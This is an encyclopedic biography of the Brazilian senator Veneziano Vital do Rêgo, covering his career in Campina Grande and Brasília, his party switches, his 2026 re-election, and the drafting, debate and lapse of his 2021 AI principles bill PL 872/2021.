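# Veneziano Vital do Rêgo: Political Career and Artificial Intelligence Bills

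## Law, city hall and the Chamber of Deputies, 1997 to 2019

Veneziano Vital do Rêgo (born 17 July 1970) is a lawyer and politician from Campina Grande, in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Paraíba, and a member of the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), a large centrist party. He has been a city councillor, mayor, federal deputy and, since 2019, senator. In March 2021 he filed PL 872/2021, a short bill of principles on artificial intelligence. Paraíba re-elected him on 4 October 2026 for a term running from February 2027 to January 2035, according to Senado Notícias' *João Azevedo e Veneziano são eleitos senadores pela Paraíba* (2026). In Brazil he goes by his first name, which also distinguishes him from his father and a brother, who both went into politics as Vital do Rêgo.

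### Offices, parties and bills in Brazil

Councillors (*vereadores*) pass a city's laws and oversee its spending. The mayor (*prefeito*) runs the city's schools, clinics, streets and buses, often with federal money. Both serve four-year terms, and a mayor can serve at most two in a row. Congress has two chambers. The Chamber of Deputies has 513 members, who serve four years and represent whole states; Paraíba has 12. The Senate has three members for each state, who serve eight years. City elections fall two years after national ones, so a deputy can run for mayor in mid-term and return to Brasília after losing, as Veneziano did in 2016.

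Party ties in Brazil are loose. Voters in deputy elections usually choose an individual candidate, and candidates have many parties to choose from. DIAP, a trade-union body that follows Congress, counted 28 in the Chamber due to take office in 2015 in its survey *Radiografia do Novo Congresso* (2014), and Paraíba's 12 deputies alone came from ten of them. A politician who wants a place on a ticket, campaign money or the governor's support can often get it by switching parties. The courts restricted this in 2007 by ruling that a deputy's seat belongs to the party, but since 2015 the law has given deputies a thirty-day window before each election in which to switch and keep the seat. Mayors and senators can switch at any time.

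A PL (*projeto de lei*) is a bill in Congress, cited by number and year. After its author files it, the bill goes to one or more committees. In each committee, a legislator called the rapporteur (*relator*) studies the text, reports on it and proposes changes, and the committee votes on the report. A favourable report does not guarantee that the bill becomes law. In *Relatório Anual*, the Chamber constitution committee's account of its work in 2015, Vidal describes most of the history of PL 7.920/2014, in which the Supreme Federal Court proposed a pay rise for court employees. The rapporteur, Arnaldo Faria de Sá, supported the bill, the committee agreed with him in March 2015 and the Senate passed it. The president then vetoed all of it, and Congress let the veto stand.

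### Training and family

Veneziano has a law degree, and DIAP's list of the deputies elected in 2014 describes him as a lawyer. His father, Antônio Vital do Rêgo, was also a lawyer, known as a courtroom orator, who led the Paraíba bar from 1985 to 1991 and served three terms in the Chamber of Deputies. The military regime cut short his second term and suspended his political rights for ten years under Institutional Act No. 5, the December 1968 decree that let it remove elected politicians. These details come from *Projeto de Lei* (Galdino, 2021), a state bill to name Campina Grande's convention centre after the father. Galdino, a state deputy, wrote it as a tribute, but the offices and dates are a matter of record.

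Veneziano, whose full name is Veneziano Vital do Rêgo Segundo Neto (*neto* means grandson), is named after a grandfather who presided over the state assembly of neighbouring Pernambuco in the 1950s. A great-uncle, Argemiro de Figueiredo, governed Paraíba in the 1930s and later spent sixteen years in the Senate. Veneziano's mother, Nilda Gondim, was a federal deputy until early 2015 and entered the Senate as José Maranhão's substitute. His brother, Vital do Rêgo Filho, became a senator in 2011 and resigned in December 2014 to join the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending.

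### Councillor and mayor in Campina Grande

Veneziano won his first seat on the city council in 1996, at 26, and served two terms, from January 1997 to the end of 2004. His brother had left the council two years before Veneziano arrived. At that time Veneziano belonged to the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), which he had joined in 1993 after about a year in the small Social Labour Party (PST).

He won the 2004 mayoral election by 791 votes, took office in January 2005, won a second term in 2008 and left at the end of 2012. PB Agora's *Após reeleição, Veneziano afirma que disputa de 2026 foi mais difícil* (2026) reported that on 15 October 2026, eleven days after his re-election to the Senate, he compared his Senate campaign with the 2004 race and called the Senate campaign the hardest of his career.

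Around the start of his time as mayor, he changed party again, joining the PMDB (renamed the MDB in December 2017). Vidal dates the move to 2005, while other biographies date it to 2004. His brother also moved from the PST to the PDT and then to the PMDB, though not in the same years. The family's alliances seem a likelier explanation for this than two separate changes of conviction.

Veneziano wrote the fullest account of his eight years in city hall. He wrote it to support his candidacy, publishing it in July 2016 as the opening of *Plano de Governo Veneziano 2017-2020*, the manifesto for his attempt to return as mayor. The account is most precise on health care. He writes that in 2005 he found 34 working teams of the family health programme, which sends doctors, nurses and community health workers into the neighbourhoods, and that he left 96, enough to cover just over 84% of the city.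 Malvinas, the most populous district, went from no team to ten. Dental surgeries in the programme's clinics rose from 11 to 41.

The public works on his list include:

- a bus interchange, the Terminal de Integração, which let passengers change lines on a single fare;
- the Vila Olímpica Plínio Lemos, a sports complex;
- a rebuilt Prata market, for stallholders who had been trading in poor conditions;
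- an emergency care unit and a hospital for children and adolescents;
- a street-paving programme, Vias Abertas, and a housing programme, Casa da Gente.

He gives only rough figures for paving and housing, "hundreds of kilometres" of paved streets and homes for "thousands" of residents. He also mentions a refit of the Parque do Povo, where Campina Grande holds its June festival, paid for with more than R$5 million from the Ministry of Tourism and a contribution from the city.

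That ministry money makes the record harder to judge. Veneziano acknowledges in his manifesto that partnership with the federal government made most of these achievements possible. Several of the projects in poorer districts belonged to the Growth Acceleration Programme (PAC), a federal investment scheme. A mayor still has to draw up projects, sign agreements and get things built, but the works from those years reflect federal spending as well as city hall's efforts, and the manifesto provides no way to divide the credit.

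On the economy, he relies on outside rankings, chiefly the municipal development index of Firjan, the industry federation of Rio de Janeiro. The index runs from 0 to 1 and averages three scores. Campina Grande scored 0.7393 in 2011, up from 0.7097, while Paraíba as a whole scored 0.6351.

| Firjan index, 2011 | Campina Grande | Paraíba |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and income | 0.7620 | 0.4937 |
| Education | 0.6762 | 0.6394 |
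| Health | 0.7798 | 0.7723 |
| Average | 0.7393 | 0.6351 |

About 86% of the city's lead over the state comes from jobs and income. In health, where Veneziano gives his most impressive figures, the city was barely ahead. The comparison also favours the city, because the state's score includes many small rural municipalities and Campina Grande is the state's second-largest city. The numbers do support his claim that the city had a strong labour market by the end of his time there. It is unclear how much of that he caused, because Brazil's economy had grown fast for most of the period. He does name employers that arrived in those years with some help from the city, including the call-centre company AeC, which he credits with an investment of over R$12 million and an initial 5,000 jobs.

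### The 2016 race for mayor

Veneziano was a federal deputy when he sought to return as mayor of Campina Grande. He wrote that the city had done well in national rankings while he ran it and had dropped out of them in the three and a half years since. He also accused his successors of having almost stopped expanding family health coverage, which stood at about 86% in May 2016. By his own figures, though, coverage had already passed 84% when he left office, and the last neighbourhoods to be covered are seldom easy to reach.

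The programme was long and mostly practical. He promised family health teams for the whole city, a centre for urgent dental care, the completion of stalled nurseries and more full-time schools in the poorest districts. For technology in public services, he proposed more computer laboratories in schools, a survey of how teachers could use new software, and remote health care. He lost the election and kept his seat in the Chamber. In 2020 his wife, Ana Cláudia Vital, ran for mayor and also lost. Veneziano took leave from the Senate for her campaign, Congresso em Foco reported.

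### Federal deputy, 2015 to 2019

In October 2014 Veneziano was elected to the Chamber of Deputies with 177,680 votes, 9.17% of the valid total and the second-highest count in Paraíba, about 2,200 behind Pedro Cunha Lima. Officials calculate a state's electoral quotient by dividing its valid votes by its number of seats. In Paraíba that year, 1,936,819 votes divided by 12 seats gave a quotient of 161,402. Most deputies fall short of the quotient and win their seats with votes pooled across their list. Only three of Paraíba's 117 candidates passed it in 2014, and none had in 2010. Veneziano exceeded it by more than 16,000 votes, and the surplus helped the rest of his list.

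DIAP's analysts thought that family had surely played a part. Cunha Lima was a senator's son and Veneziano a senator's brother, and five of the state's 12 new deputies had close relatives in established politics. The point is fair, but Veneziano had also just spent eight years running a large city, which makes it hard to separate voters' familiarity with his family from their familiarity with him as mayor.

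On 10 March 2015 the Constitution and Justice Committee elected him third vice-president, behind its chair, Arthur Lira, and two other deputies. The committee was a good place for a first-term member to learn how bills pass or fail, because it checks whether proposals are compatible with the constitution and so handles a large share of the Chamber's business. Vidal counts 1,486 items in 124 meetings between March and December 2015, or about twelve per meeting. They ranged from new laws on mediation and arbitration to a national day of forgiveness. The committee also held hearings on defamation in social networks and on abuse of women online. Rodrigo Pacheco of Minas Gerais, another newcomer, coordinated the PMDB's members on the committee. He later presided over the Senate and wrote PL 2338/2023, the AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024.

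The committee's fiercest dispute that year was over a constitutional amendment to lower the age of criminal responsibility from 18 to 16. The rapporteur, Luiz Couto, also from Paraíba, recommended that the committee reject the proposal as inadmissible. On 31 March 2015 the members rejected his report by 43 to 21, then adopted Marcos Rogério's opinion that the proposal was admissible by 42 to 17. The PMDB let its deputies vote as they chose.

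In *Mapa de Votações*, a DIAP guide to the main roll calls of 2015 to 2019, Queiroz highlights the votes on a public spending cap and an overhaul of labour law. A separate heading covers votes in which Congress sat in political judgment: the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff, the expulsion of the Chamber's former president, Eduardo Cunha, and the two criminal charges that federal prosecutors brought against President Michel Temer in 2017. Veneziano voted for Rousseff's impeachment in April 2016, sixteen months after she had appointed his brother to the audit court. Her removal made Temer, her vice-president and a member of Veneziano's party, president of Brazil.

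Veneziano left the MDB in April 2018, at the end of that year's window for deputies to switch parties, and joined the centre-left Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB). He had been an MDB member for about thirteen years, much longer than most Brazilian politicians stay in one party. Ricardo Coutinho of the PSB had been re-elected governor of Paraíba in 2014, and a candidate for statewide office had good reason to want the support of the governor's party. Six months after switching, Veneziano won a Senate seat on the PSB ticket. He left the Chamber at the end of January 2019 and returned to the MDB in 2021.

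## Senate elections, parties and leadership posts

### The 2018 election and two years in the PSB

Paraíba elected two senators in October 2018, and each voter had two votes. Veneziano came first with about 845,000 votes, a little ahead of Daniella Ribeiro of the Progressistas (PP), who took the other seat. Cássio Cunha Lima, father of the deputy Pedro Cunha Lima, lost his bid for re-election. His family and Veneziano's had long been rivals in Campina Grande.

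Veneziano's main ally was the outgoing governor, Ricardo Coutinho. Coutinho's chosen successor, João Azevêdo, won the governorship for the PSB at the same election. Azevêdo fell out with Coutinho and left the party within about a year of taking office, while Veneziano stayed a year longer.

Those two years in Brasília included the 2019 pension reform, a new legal framework for water and sewerage, and the first wave of the pandemic. Veneziano later cited all three as proof that the Senate could handle divisive subjects.

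### Back to the MDB

On 12 January 2021 Veneziano rejoined the MDB, together with Rose de Freitas of Espírito Santo. Their arrival gave the party 15 of the 81 senators and extended its lead as the largest party in the Senate. The MDB hoped Simone Tebet would win the election for Senate president on 1 February, but Rodrigo Pacheco, then in the centre-right Democrats (DEM), already had a good deal of support.

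Veneziano told Congresso em Foco that other parties had also invited him, and that he chose the MDB for its ideas and his friendships there. He thanked the PSB and attributed his departure to local circumstances, which he did not describe. The most likely cause is the quarrel between Coutinho and Azevêdo, since Coutinho had kept control of the PSB in Paraíba. The move also had a clear advantage, because parties claim Senate posts according to their size and Veneziano was going from a small bench to the biggest one. Three weeks later he was the MDB's candidate for first vice-president.

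His mother was already substituting for José Maranhão, who was gravely ill with Covid-19 and died that February. She and her son therefore held two of Paraíba's Senate seats until her term ended in early 2023.

### What the first vice-president does

A seven-member board runs the Senate. It consists of the president, two vice-presidents and four secretaries, who all serve two-year terms. Senators elect the president first and the others at a separate meeting. Under the standing orders, the parties should share the posts in proportion to their size, as far as possible. Party leaders therefore usually agree on who will fill most of the posts before the vote, and a contested post is a sign that they failed to reach a deal.

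The first vice-president presides whenever the Senate president is away or cannot act. Whoever presides opens and closes the sitting, gives senators the floor, rules on points of order, puts questions to the vote and announces the results. The vice-president also has a rarely needed constitutional duty to promulgate a law if the president of Brazil and then the Senate president each fail to do so within 48 hours.

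The Senate's vice-president gains visibility and a seat in the board's discussions, but the Senate's president normally controls the agenda, so the vice-president cannot alone bring a favoured bill to a vote. The vice-president is also not in the line of succession to the presidency of Brazil, and at joint sittings of Congress the first vice-president of the Chamber stands in for the Senate's president.

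### The vote of February 2021

The MDB dropped Tebet's candidacy before the vote for Senate president because it wanted the first vice-presidency, Congresso em Foco reported. Tebet ran without her party, and Pacheco beat her by 57 votes to 21. The Social Democratic Party (PSD), whose senator Antonio Anastasia had held the first vice-presidency, refused to give it up and nominated Lucas Barreto of Amapá. The first vice-presidency was the only contested post on the board.

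The verbatim record of 2 February, Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião Preparatória* (2021), gives both candidates' speeches. Barreto presented himself as the successor in a post the PSD already held. Eduardo Gomes and Fernando Bezerra Coelho had given up their own bids within the MDB in favour of Veneziano, who argued that posts should be shared proportionally among the parties and that the MDB was asking for its share. He criticised politicians who build careers on denouncing politics, and named tax reform and a new round of emergency aid as the work ahead. He also said that Barreto was not an adversary. The two men hardly differed on policy, and senators were choosing between their parties' claims to the post.

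Before the voting, Pacheco announced that the winner would need an absolute majority of the Senate, or 41 of 81 votes. After the last ballot, but before anyone opened the boxes, Marcos Rogério objected. He pointed out that Article 60 of the standing orders requires only a majority of votes with most senators present. Omar Aziz replied that an earlier president of the Senate, Eunício Oliveira, had already settled the point in favour of 41, and that the Senate should not reinterpret the rule at every election.

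Renan Calheiros, a former president of the Senate, proposed that the two candidates agree that whoever received more votes would win, so that neither would appeal or go to court. Both accepted. Tebet asked for the record to show that this was an exception, because the pandemic had kept several colleagues away. Senado Federal's *Relatório da Presidência 2021* records the decision as a procedural agreement that left Oliveira's precedent in place.

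Tellers counted 73 ballots, 40 for Veneziano and 33 for Barreto. Under the rule Pacheco first announced, Veneziano would have been one vote short. The agreement settled the election that afternoon, but it hardly seems a favour to him, since neither candidate knew the count when he accepted it. With a seven-vote lead, he would also have been the favourite in any second ballot. Five weeks later he filed PL 872/2021.

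### The 2022 race for governor

Veneziano ran for governor of Paraíba in October 2022, halfway through his Senate term. Senators do not have to resign to run for governor, so he did not risk his seat or the vice-presidency. His main opponent was Azevêdo, who had returned to the PSB and was seeking a second term. The Workers' Party (PT) supported Veneziano. Coutinho, who had won alongside both men in 2018 and was by then a PT member, ran for the Senate on Veneziano's ticket.

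Veneziano finished fourth with about 17% of the valid vote, behind Azevêdo, Pedro Cunha Lima and Nilvan Ferreira, the candidate of Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL). Azevêdo then defeated Cunha Lima in the run-off. Coutinho also lost.

### In the chair on 1 February 2023

Pacheco sought a second term as president of the Senate in February 2023. Because he could not preside over an election in which he was a candidate, Veneziano presided as vice-president, as Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião Preparatória* (2023) records. Rioters had stormed the Congress building on 8 January, and the election had become a test of strength between Pacheco and Rogério Marinho of the PL, a former minister under Bolsonaro. A third candidate, Eduardo Girão, used his speech to withdraw in Marinho's favour.

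Veneziano first had to decide whether party leaders could announce their parties' choices from the floor. Randolfe Rodrigues wanted them to, but Carlos Portinho, from Marinho's camp, wanted the chair to forbid it. Veneziano ruled for Portinho, citing two articles of the standing orders that restrict speeches at such meetings and exclude voting recommendations in elections. Another senator, Irajá, said he had missed the ruling because of noise in the chamber and asked to hear it again.

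A sharper dispute followed over whether ballots had to be secret. Jorge Kajuru asked why senators could no longer show their marked ballots, as some had done at the previous election. Veneziano answered that the rules required a secret vote. Girão said he would show his ballot anyway. When Alessandro Vieira asked what would happen to a senator who did, Veneziano said that the penalties included annulling the vote and that he would much rather not apply them. He confirmed the penalties when Marinho pressed him.

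Marinho objected that secrecy exists to protect voters from reprisals, so a senator who does not fear them should be free to give it up. He added that the Senate had let colleagues do so before. Girão accused the chair of intimidation. Veneziano called that a provocation, but then softened his position, saying he had only said that it would be much better if nobody displayed a ballot. The text of the rules supported him, though recent practice did not. The tellers counted all 81 ballots as valid, 49 for Pacheco and 32 for Marinho, so Veneziano never carried out his threat.

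### A second term, and the end of it

The next day senators gave Veneziano two more years as first vice-president, this time without an opponent. Eliziane Gama had planned to run for the board, but she had just joined the PSD, Pacheco's party since late 2021. Because the PSD already held the presidency, she withdrew and supported Veneziano. According to Senado Federal's *3ª Reunião Preparatória* (2023), the slate passed by 66 votes to 12, with two abstentions. Senators voted on all the posts at once, so the result is a weak measure of Veneziano's own standing. Leila Barros and Soraya Thronicke protested that morning that the parties had nominated no women to the six posts.

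He left the post on 1 February 2025, when the Senate elected its next board. Congresso em Foco reported that Davi Alcolumbre became president with 73 votes and Eduardo Gomes became first vice-president. According to Brasil de Fato, senators chose Gomes and the rest of the board by acclamation. Gomes, one of the two colleagues who had made way for Veneziano in 2021, had since moved from the MDB to the PL.

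Veneziano was first vice-president of the Senate for four years, from February 2021 to February 2025. Reports of the 2025 election agree that Gomes won the post, and because boards serve for two years, his term runs until early 2027. Some encyclopedia pages still list Veneziano as the incumbent. Senado Notícias, the Senate's own news service, did the same in a short biography on election night in October 2026, probably because nobody had updated an old text.

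### Re-election in 2026

PB Agora's *Senador Veneziano escolhe segundo suplente da sua chapa* (2026) describes Veneziano as also being state president of the MDB by August 2026. A party's state president usually leads its talks with other parties over who runs for which office, and he entered the election as both candidate and negotiator. The MDB's candidate for governor was Cícero Lucena, a former mayor of João Pessoa, the state capital.

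The choice of substitutes linked the two campaigns. Every candidate for the Senate runs with two substitutes, who take over in turn if the senator dies, resigns or goes on long leave. In late July Veneziano's campaign confirmed Lucena's daughter Janine, a former health official in João Pessoa, as first substitute, according to PB Agora's *Filha de Cícero é confirmada como primeira suplente de Veneziano ao Senado* (2026). The second was Paulo Rebello, former head of the federal agency that regulates private health insurance. Veneziano's mother had already shown that a substitute's position is worth having.

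On 14 August the PDT, Veneziano's former party, endorsed both him and Lucena. PB Agora's *Veneziano cita Brizola ao enaltecer apoio do PDT à sua reeleição* (2026) reported that Veneziano thanked the party's national president, Carlos Lupi, and quoted its founder, Leonel Brizola.

Ten candidates competed for two seats. The list in Senado Notícias' *Candidatos 2026, Paraíba* (2026) includes Azevêdo, who had given up the governorship that year, and Marcelo Queiroga of the PL, Bolsonaro's last health minister. It also includes a second MDB candidate, André Gadelha, a former mayor of Sousa. Daniella Ribeiro, who held the other seat up for election, did not run.

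Veneziano campaigned on his record. In July he said that people in Paraíba recognised what he had done in Brasília, according to PB Agora's *Veneziano destaca confiança na corrida para o Senado* (2026). The election-night biography from Senado Notícias does not mention artificial intelligence among the causes he had defended as a senator, which it lists as follows: regional development, infrastructure and transport, stronger municipalities, education, health and the protection of workers.

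With 99.08% of the votes counted on 4 October, the two winners were well apart:

| Candidate | Party | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| João Azevêdo | PSB | 1,379,663 |
| Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | MDB | 963,515 |

At the same rate, the uncounted remainder would have added about 9,000 votes to Veneziano's total. He already had well over 100,000 more votes than in 2018, but he was more than 400,000 behind Azevêdo. He won heavy support in Campina Grande, where he celebrated that night outside his campaign headquarters. PB Agora's *Veneziano faz história e se torna o quarto senador a se reeleger* (2026) describes the result as historic for the state, although it calls him the fourth senator from Paraíba to win re-election in its headline and the third in its summary.

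His allies Lucena and Gadelha both lost. Lucena was beaten in the first round by Lucas Ribeiro, Daniella Ribeiro's son, who had been Azevêdo's deputy and had succeeded him as governor. Many people who voted for Veneziano must have rejected the rest of his ticket, which is easy to do because each voter casts two votes for the Senate and a separate one for governor. His win was a personal victory more than a party one, and it leaves him in Brasília without an ally as governor. The Senate elects its next board in February 2027, when his new term begins.

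## The 2021 artificial intelligence bill

Veneziano filed PL 872/2021 on 12 March 2021, five weeks after becoming first vice-president of the Senate. The official text, Vital do Rêgo's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), has six articles and a short statement of reasons, which take up four pages after a cover sheet. The draft's heading still gives the year as 2020. Unless that is a mistake, he had the text ready before he won the post, so the post had less to do with the bill's origin than the dates suggest.

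### The six articles

Article 1 sets the bill's scope as the use of AI in Brazil. Article 2 lists four foundations: respect for ethics, human rights, democratic values and diversity; the protection of privacy and personal data; transparent, reliable and secure systems; and a guarantee of human intervention "whenever necessary". The bill does not specify who decides when intervention is necessary or what the person who intervenes may do.

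Article 3 lists the bill's aims as inclusive growth and sustainable development, research and entrepreneurship, and better services for the population. Vital do Rêgo's *Bill of Law No. 872 of 2021* (2021), an English translation, misnumbers this article as a second Article 2, so its article numbers may not match citations to the original.

Article 4 is the core of the bill. Under it, "AI solutions" must:

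1. respect people's autonomy;
2. be compatible with social and cultural diversity, and not restrict personal choices of lifestyle;
3. preserve the bonds of solidarity between peoples and between generations;
4. be open to democratic scrutiny, and allow public debate and control;
5. contain safety and protection tools that allow human intervention;
6. provide traceable decisions, without discriminatory or prejudiced bias;
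7. follow governance standards that ensure continuous management and mitigation of risks.

Autonomy, diversity, solidarity and democratic scrutiny are political ideals that seem hard to test software for. Human intervention, traceability and risk management are closer to things a company could build and an inspector could check.

Article 5 sets out seven guidelines for the federal government, the states, the Federal District and the municipalities. They cover digital education, policies to train workers, the gradual adoption of AI, public and private investment in research, cooperation between government, industry and research centres, tax incentives for companies that invest in innovation, and AI training for technology professionals. The bill sets no amounts or deadlines for these measures. Under Article 6, the law would take effect on the day of publication, with no period for companies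 to adapt.

### What the bill lacked

The bill does not define AI, and people disagree about what counts. An aircraft's autopilot makes decisions in place of a pilot, but an official at the July 2021 debate on the bill argued that it is not AI because it follows fixed rules. A judge applying PL 872 would have had to settle such questions without guidance from the text.

Veneziano's bill also named no regulator, set no penalties and had no liability rules to determine who pays when a system causes harm. Article 4 makes the lack of liability rules worse because it places duties on "solutions" rather than on specific people or organizations. If a hospital buys diagnostic software from one company, which built it on another company's model, the article doesn't specify which of the three must make the software's decisions traceable. Victims would still have had the civil and consumer codes, as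 they do without the bill.

### His reasons

Veneziano began his argument for the bill by citing forecasts from the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40%. Those figures come from a study of twelve developed economies that did not include Brazil. He added that many countries already had national AI strategies and concluded that Brazil needed a law.

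He said the bill was meant to bring international ethical standards into Brazilian law, and he singled out two documents. The Montreal Declaration is a list of ten ethical principles for AI, which the University of Montreal published in 2018 after consulting specialists and the public. The May 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, sets out non-binding principles for trustworthy AI. Brazil is not an OECD member but endorsed the recommendation that month.

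The first four requirements of Article 4 closely follow the wording of the Declaration's principles on autonomy, solidarity, democratic participation and diversity, down to the phrase about lifestyle choices. Article 3 takes "inclusive growth" and "sustainable development" from the OECD's first principle. Much of the bill's vagueness comes from these two documents, which were written to guide conduct and did not need to specify who would be punished for what. Veneziano turned their guidance into obligations without adding the provisions needed to enforce them.

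### On the agenda for a day

During the pandemic, the Senate met remotely under special rules, its committees were largely idle, and bills could skip them and go straight to the floor. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), the official record of the bill's progress, shows no activity for ten weeks after the filing. On 25 May, the Senate named Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur and put PL 872 on the next day's agenda, so senators could have voted on a general AI law before any committee had studied it.

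Eight senators proposed 17 amendments before the deadline of 2 p.m. on 26 May. Weverton wrote six of them. Jean-Paul Prates wanted risk assessments, and Rogério Carvalho wanted stronger rules on transparency, job policies and incentives for start-ups. Other proposals dealt with disinformation and hate speech, people with disabilities, civil liability and a more precise definition of AI. Several would have filled gaps in the bill, though together they would have made it a much larger law.

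Styvenson Valentim, who wrote the last amendment, also asked the Senate to consider PL 872 together with his own PL 5051/2019. His bill was stricter on human control. It treated AI as an aid to human decisions in every case and made the human supervisor liable for damage.

The Senate took PL 872 off the agenda that day and on 27 May approved a special debate on it. Gomes had requested the debate with 22 other senators, from Flávio Bolsonaro on the right to Humberto Costa of the PT. Veneziano did not sign the request.

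### The debate of 16 July 2021

Eduardo Girão chaired the session at Gomes's invitation. The verbatim transcript, Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), covers just over four hours and twelve guests, who each had five minutes for opening remarks. Four came from federal ministries, four from technology business associations, and the others from the data protection authority, its advisory council, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy and a university. Nobody spoke for trade unions or consumer groups, so the session shows more about the concerns of government and industry than about those of the people the bill was meant to protect.

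Almost everyone praised Veneziano for raising the subject. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the federal secretary for digital government, saw merit in setting principles on ethics and privacy. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who represented the Senate on the data protection council, thought a simple, general text was a sensible way to open the discussion, since a complete law would probably have failed at that stage. He also said principles would not be enough, and asked for a system with record-keeping duties, inspections and penalties.

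Jackline Conca of the Ministry of Economy criticized the drafting in the most detail. She said that limiting the law to use "in Brazil" could cause confusion because many products Brazilians use are developed abroad. The bill did not distinguish between citizens, public bodies and companies, and could place duties on people who did not know they were using AI. She asked whether it made sense to demand democratic scrutiny of an algorithm that controls sensors in a factory. She also wanted clearer definitions of "gradual adoption", "traceable decisions" and "autonomy", and some protection for trade secrets.

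Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, explained that most current AI is a statistical model that learns from data, and that developers can reduce its bias but not remove it. The sixth requirement of Article 4, read literally, would therefore have outlawed most of the technology. She criticized the bill for lacking fines and a supervisory body, and said that a film recommendation and a recommendation for medical treatment should not fall under the same rules. When a member of the public asked whether PL 872 or the Chamber's PL 21/2020 was better, she replied that they had the same defects. She noted that the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was 108 pages long, while the Chamber's bill was seven pages and the Senate's was four.

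The business associations worried instead that the law would do too much. Loren Spíndola of Abes, the software companies' association, described a spam filter that had to wait for someone to confirm each message and a pacemaker that needed a doctor's approval before acting. Rafael Krug of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, warned of traffic officers posted at every automated traffic light. These are good objections to a rule requiring human supervision of everything, and Krug was criticizing Valentim's amendment. They are weaker objections to Veneziano's text, which provided for human intervention only when necessary and for tools to make it possible, a requirement that an off switch would arguably have met.

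Krug and Spíndola had a stronger case against "gradual adoption". Spíndola pointed out that the bill set no criteria for it, so it could slow down mature, reliable products as well as experimental ones. Rose de Freitas had already proposed deleting "gradual adoption" from the bill.

The guests disagreed about whether Brazil needed a stricter law or hardly any law, but most agreed that it should not pass one soon. Several, including Waldemar Ortunho of the data protection authority, recommended rules that depended on the risk of each use. Gomes asked in writing whether it made sense to regulate AI while the data protection law was still so new, and Marcio Migon of the internet steering committee answered "no". Girão had suggested a vote in the second half of the year, but after Kaufman called that hasty, he apologised and said more debates would be needed. Senator Izalci Lucas thought the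 bill should not pass that year and perhaps not the next.

Veneziano did not speak during the session, so he did not answer the criticisms made by Conca and Kaufman there. Girão did not name him among the senators who had connected at the start, and twice asked staff to send him a suggestion by Esperidião Amin, who wanted the law to provide for its own periodic review. Veneziano may have been following the session, since it was remote. Gomes did not speak either, but he sent questions for Girão to read out.

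### From three bills to a new one

In October 2021 Rodrigo Cunha asked that the Senate's science and technology committee examine PL 872, but the Senate never voted on the request. By then the Chamber had passed PL 21/2020, a bill by deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and the Senate had three general AI bills to consider.

On 3 February 2022 the Senate's presidency ordered joint consideration (*tramitação conjunta*) of PL 872, PL 5051/2019 and PL 21/2020. Under this procedure, bills on the same subject move together, with one rapporteur and one report. The rapporteur usually picks one bill to approve, often after rewriting it, and recommends shelving the others. An author may therefore see the subject advance but their own text shelved.

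Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a Commission of Jurists soon afterwards to draft a single text to replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The Senate added the commission's report to the file of PL 872 on 8 December 2022. It takes up more than 900 pages of the Senate's official gazette. In February 2023, Abes and another business group asked in writing for a broad public consultation before any vote on it.

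Pacheco filed the jurists' draft as a new bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023. PL 872 is part of the history of PL 2338 because it was one of the three bills the jurists set out to replace. But Pacheco was the author of the new bill, and the jurists wrote its text.

### The committee and the vote of December 2024

On 16 August 2023 the Senate grouped PL 2338 with PL 872 and four other bills and sent them all to the CTIA, its temporary committee on AI, where Veneziano had a seat. Gomes was again the rapporteur. The committee held 14 public hearings, and Alves, Kaufman and Spíndola returned to speak.

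The official page for PL 872 lists all of this activity, including amendments numbered up to 244. Only the 17 amendments from May 2021 were to Veneziano's bill. The numbering started again in 2023, and the later amendments concerned PL 2338 or its rewrite.

Gomes presented his first report on 7 June 2024. He recommended approving PL 2338 with a substitute text (*substitutivo*) that fully replaced its original wording, and declaring the other bills lapsed. He revised the substitute several times over the next six months but never changed his advice on PL 872. The committee approved his report on 5 December.

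The full Senate passed the substitute on 10 December 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records four senators against it: Cleitinho, Hamilton Mourão, Magno Malta and Girão, who had chaired the debate in 2021. A substitute needs a second round of discussion, but nobody proposed further changes, so the Senate adopted it without another vote.

Seven bills lapsed with that decision, including two by Veneziano, PL 872/2021 and PL 266/2024. A bill lapses (*fica prejudicada*) when the chamber has already settled its subject through another text. The Senate archived PL 872 that evening without rejecting it, since senators never voted on its six articles.

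### Human intervention in the two texts

The change between 2021 and 2024 is clearest in the rules on human intervention. Suppose a company's screening software rejects a job applicant. PL 872 would have required the software to have tools that let a person intervene. The applicant could have argued that intervention was "necessary", but the bill gave her no right to demand it and no authority to complain to. The data protection law already let her request a review of an automated decision based on her personal data, though not necessarily by a person.

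The text the Senate passed in 2024 classifies systems by risk, and its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. Companies that develop, supply or use such systems also have duties. The data protection authority coordinates enforcement, and fines can reach R$50 million per violation.

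This meets several of the objections from July 2021. The spam filter and the factory sensor largely escape the heavier duties, and the applicant has a right to invoke. The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. These conditions are narrower and more precise than "whenever necessary", but applying them still requires judgement.

### PL 2338/2023 since the Senate vote

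None of these rights is yet in force. The Senate sent PL 2338 to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber can pass it, reject it or change it. Any changes would have to go back to the Senate for a final decision.

Two deputies from Paraíba have had much influence over the bill's progress. Hugo Motta presides over the Chamber, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the brother of Senator Daniella Ribeiro, is the rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. An agreement would make senators less likely to undo the deputies' changes.

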